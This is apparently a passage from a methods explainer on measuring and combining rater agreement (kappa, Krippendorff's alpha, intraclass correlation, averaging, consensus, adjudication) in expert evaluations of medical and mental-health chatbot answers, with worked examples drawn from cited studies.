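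Suppose two raters score 50 answers, and each gives fifteen 3s, twenty 4s and fifteen 5s. They give the same score to 30 answers and differ by one point on the other 20. Ordinary kappa is 0.39. The mean squared difference is 0.4, compared with 1.2 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.67. Because the two versions can give different values for the same ratings, a paper needs to specify which one it used.

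Agreement can also vary widely between the qualities being rated, and a single kappa for all of them would hide this. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated chatbots' emotional support. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user but only 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view. The 95% confidence interval for the lower figure ran from 0.04 to 0.64, so the experts may have agreed fairly well or hardly at all on endorsement.

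#### More than two raters

For larger panels, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which extends the same idea to any number of raters, or Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for missing ratings. Low and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38 for whether an answer was good enough to act on and 0.31 for which of the five answers was best. They also sorted answers into categories by relevance and evidence, with an alpha of 0.79.

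The alpha of 0.79 may overstate how far the physicians agreed about the answers themselves, because one category was for questions that a system hadn't answered, which is easy to recognise. Alpha was 0.85 for ChatGPT, which left 42% of the questions unanswered, but 0.46 for ChatRWD, which left 6% unanswered. The physicians seem to have agreed least about the answers that required the most judgement, including most of those from ChatRWD, the top-rated system.

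#### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores from two or more raters. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between raters + remaining variance)

This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. Another leaves out the variance between raters and measures only consistency, or whether raters put the answers in the same order. If one rater gives three answers 3, 4 and 5 and a stricter rater gives them 2, 3 and 4, the ICC is 1 for consistency but 0.67 for absolute agreement. Consistency is enough for ranking chatbots when every rater scores all of them, but absolute agreement matters when a score has to reach a fixed standard, such as 4 out of 5. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) therefore treats consistency,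 agreement and leniency as separate questions.

An ICC can also describe either one rater's scores or the average score of a whole panel. The average is more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out. For k raters:

ICC of the average = k × ICC of one rater / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC of one rater)

Afolabi and colleagues report an ICC of 0.49 for the average of five physicians' ratings and 0.50 for the average of ten lay people's ratings. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the ICC would be about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay person. The lay people therefore agreed with one another less than the physicians did, and their average was about as reliable only because there were twice as many of them. With two physicians, the usual number in early studies, the ICC would have been only about 0.28. The study would have needed about 21 physicians to reach 0.80.

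### Mistakes and real differences of opinion

Averaging raters' scores makes sense if they disagree because of random mistakes, such as overlooking a wrong dose or misreading a sentence, which largely cancel out with enough raters. It makes less sense if the raters have read the answer carefully and disagree about what a good answer is.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, argue that psychiatrists' disagreements are mostly of this second kind. Three psychiatrists used the same scoring criteria to rate 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities. The ICCs were very low, between 0.09 and 0.30. Agreement was lowest on answers about suicide and self-harm and highest on those about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some of the disagreement was systematic, with raters' average scores differing by up to 1.69 points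 on a five-point scale.

In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. A reply that immediately directs a suicidal person to a hotline might score well with the first and badly with the second. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such scores produces a compromise that may not match anyone's view of good care.

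The interviews make this explanation plausible, but with only three raters it is hard to separate professional philosophy from personal strictness. People can also find good reasons for a score after giving it. Experts don't always disagree about suicide, however. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated whole conversations using structured criteria with categories such as "high potential for harm", and their agreement was about 0.77. Clearer categories and more context may have helped, but the studies differed in too many ways to tell which differences mattered.

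In HealthBench, which used many more raters, Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven physicians who stood out most lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Strict and lenient physicians therefore explain little of the disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones.

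Researchers can find out how much of the disagreement is random by having raters score some answers again a few weeks later. A rater who gives a different score the second time made a mistake or was unsure. If two raters who disagreed each repeat their original score, they probably hold different views.

### Combining the scores

Researchers usually need a single score for each answer. Suppose three raters score an answer 5, 5 and 2, the last because that rater noticed a dangerous drug interaction the others missed. The average is 4 and the majority score is 5, so either would record a dangerous answer as a good one. If the raters discuss their scores, they may all settle on 2.

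**Averaging** uses every rater's score and doesn't require the raters to meet. But scores of 1 and 5 have the same average as two 3s, so researchers should also report how far apart the scores were. An average can also mislead when researchers use it to test an LLM grader. In *What Users Cannot See*, the LLM graders agreed with the experts' average on endorsement (0.63 and 0.65) more closely than the two experts agreed with each other (0.40). The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the graders are better than people, because averaging removes some of each expert's individual variation.

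A majority vote suits yes-or-no verdicts but doesn't show how far raters agreed. Low and colleagues counted an answer as good enough to act on if at least five of the nine physicians said so, which gave a five-to-four split the same result as a unanimous vote.

**Consensus** works best when some raters have overlooked something that others can point out. But a senior colleague may win the argument by rank. Researchers also can't tell from the agreed scores how far the raters agreed at first, so they have to measure agreement before the discussion. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of answers to people with symptoms of psychosis, the researchers first checked that the raters agreed well, then created a set of consensus verdicts.

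**Adjudication** means another person, often a more experienced one, decides the cases the raters disagree on. It takes less time than discussing every case, but the disputed scores depend on one person's judgement. An adjudicator who sees only the disputed answers can't correct a mistake that both raters made.

None of these methods can settle a question on which competent clinicians disagree. In such cases, researchers can report the split, for example that two of three psychiatrists considered a reply safe, and give each side's reasons. If they also publish every rater's original scores, readers can see which answers were disputed and combine the scores differently.
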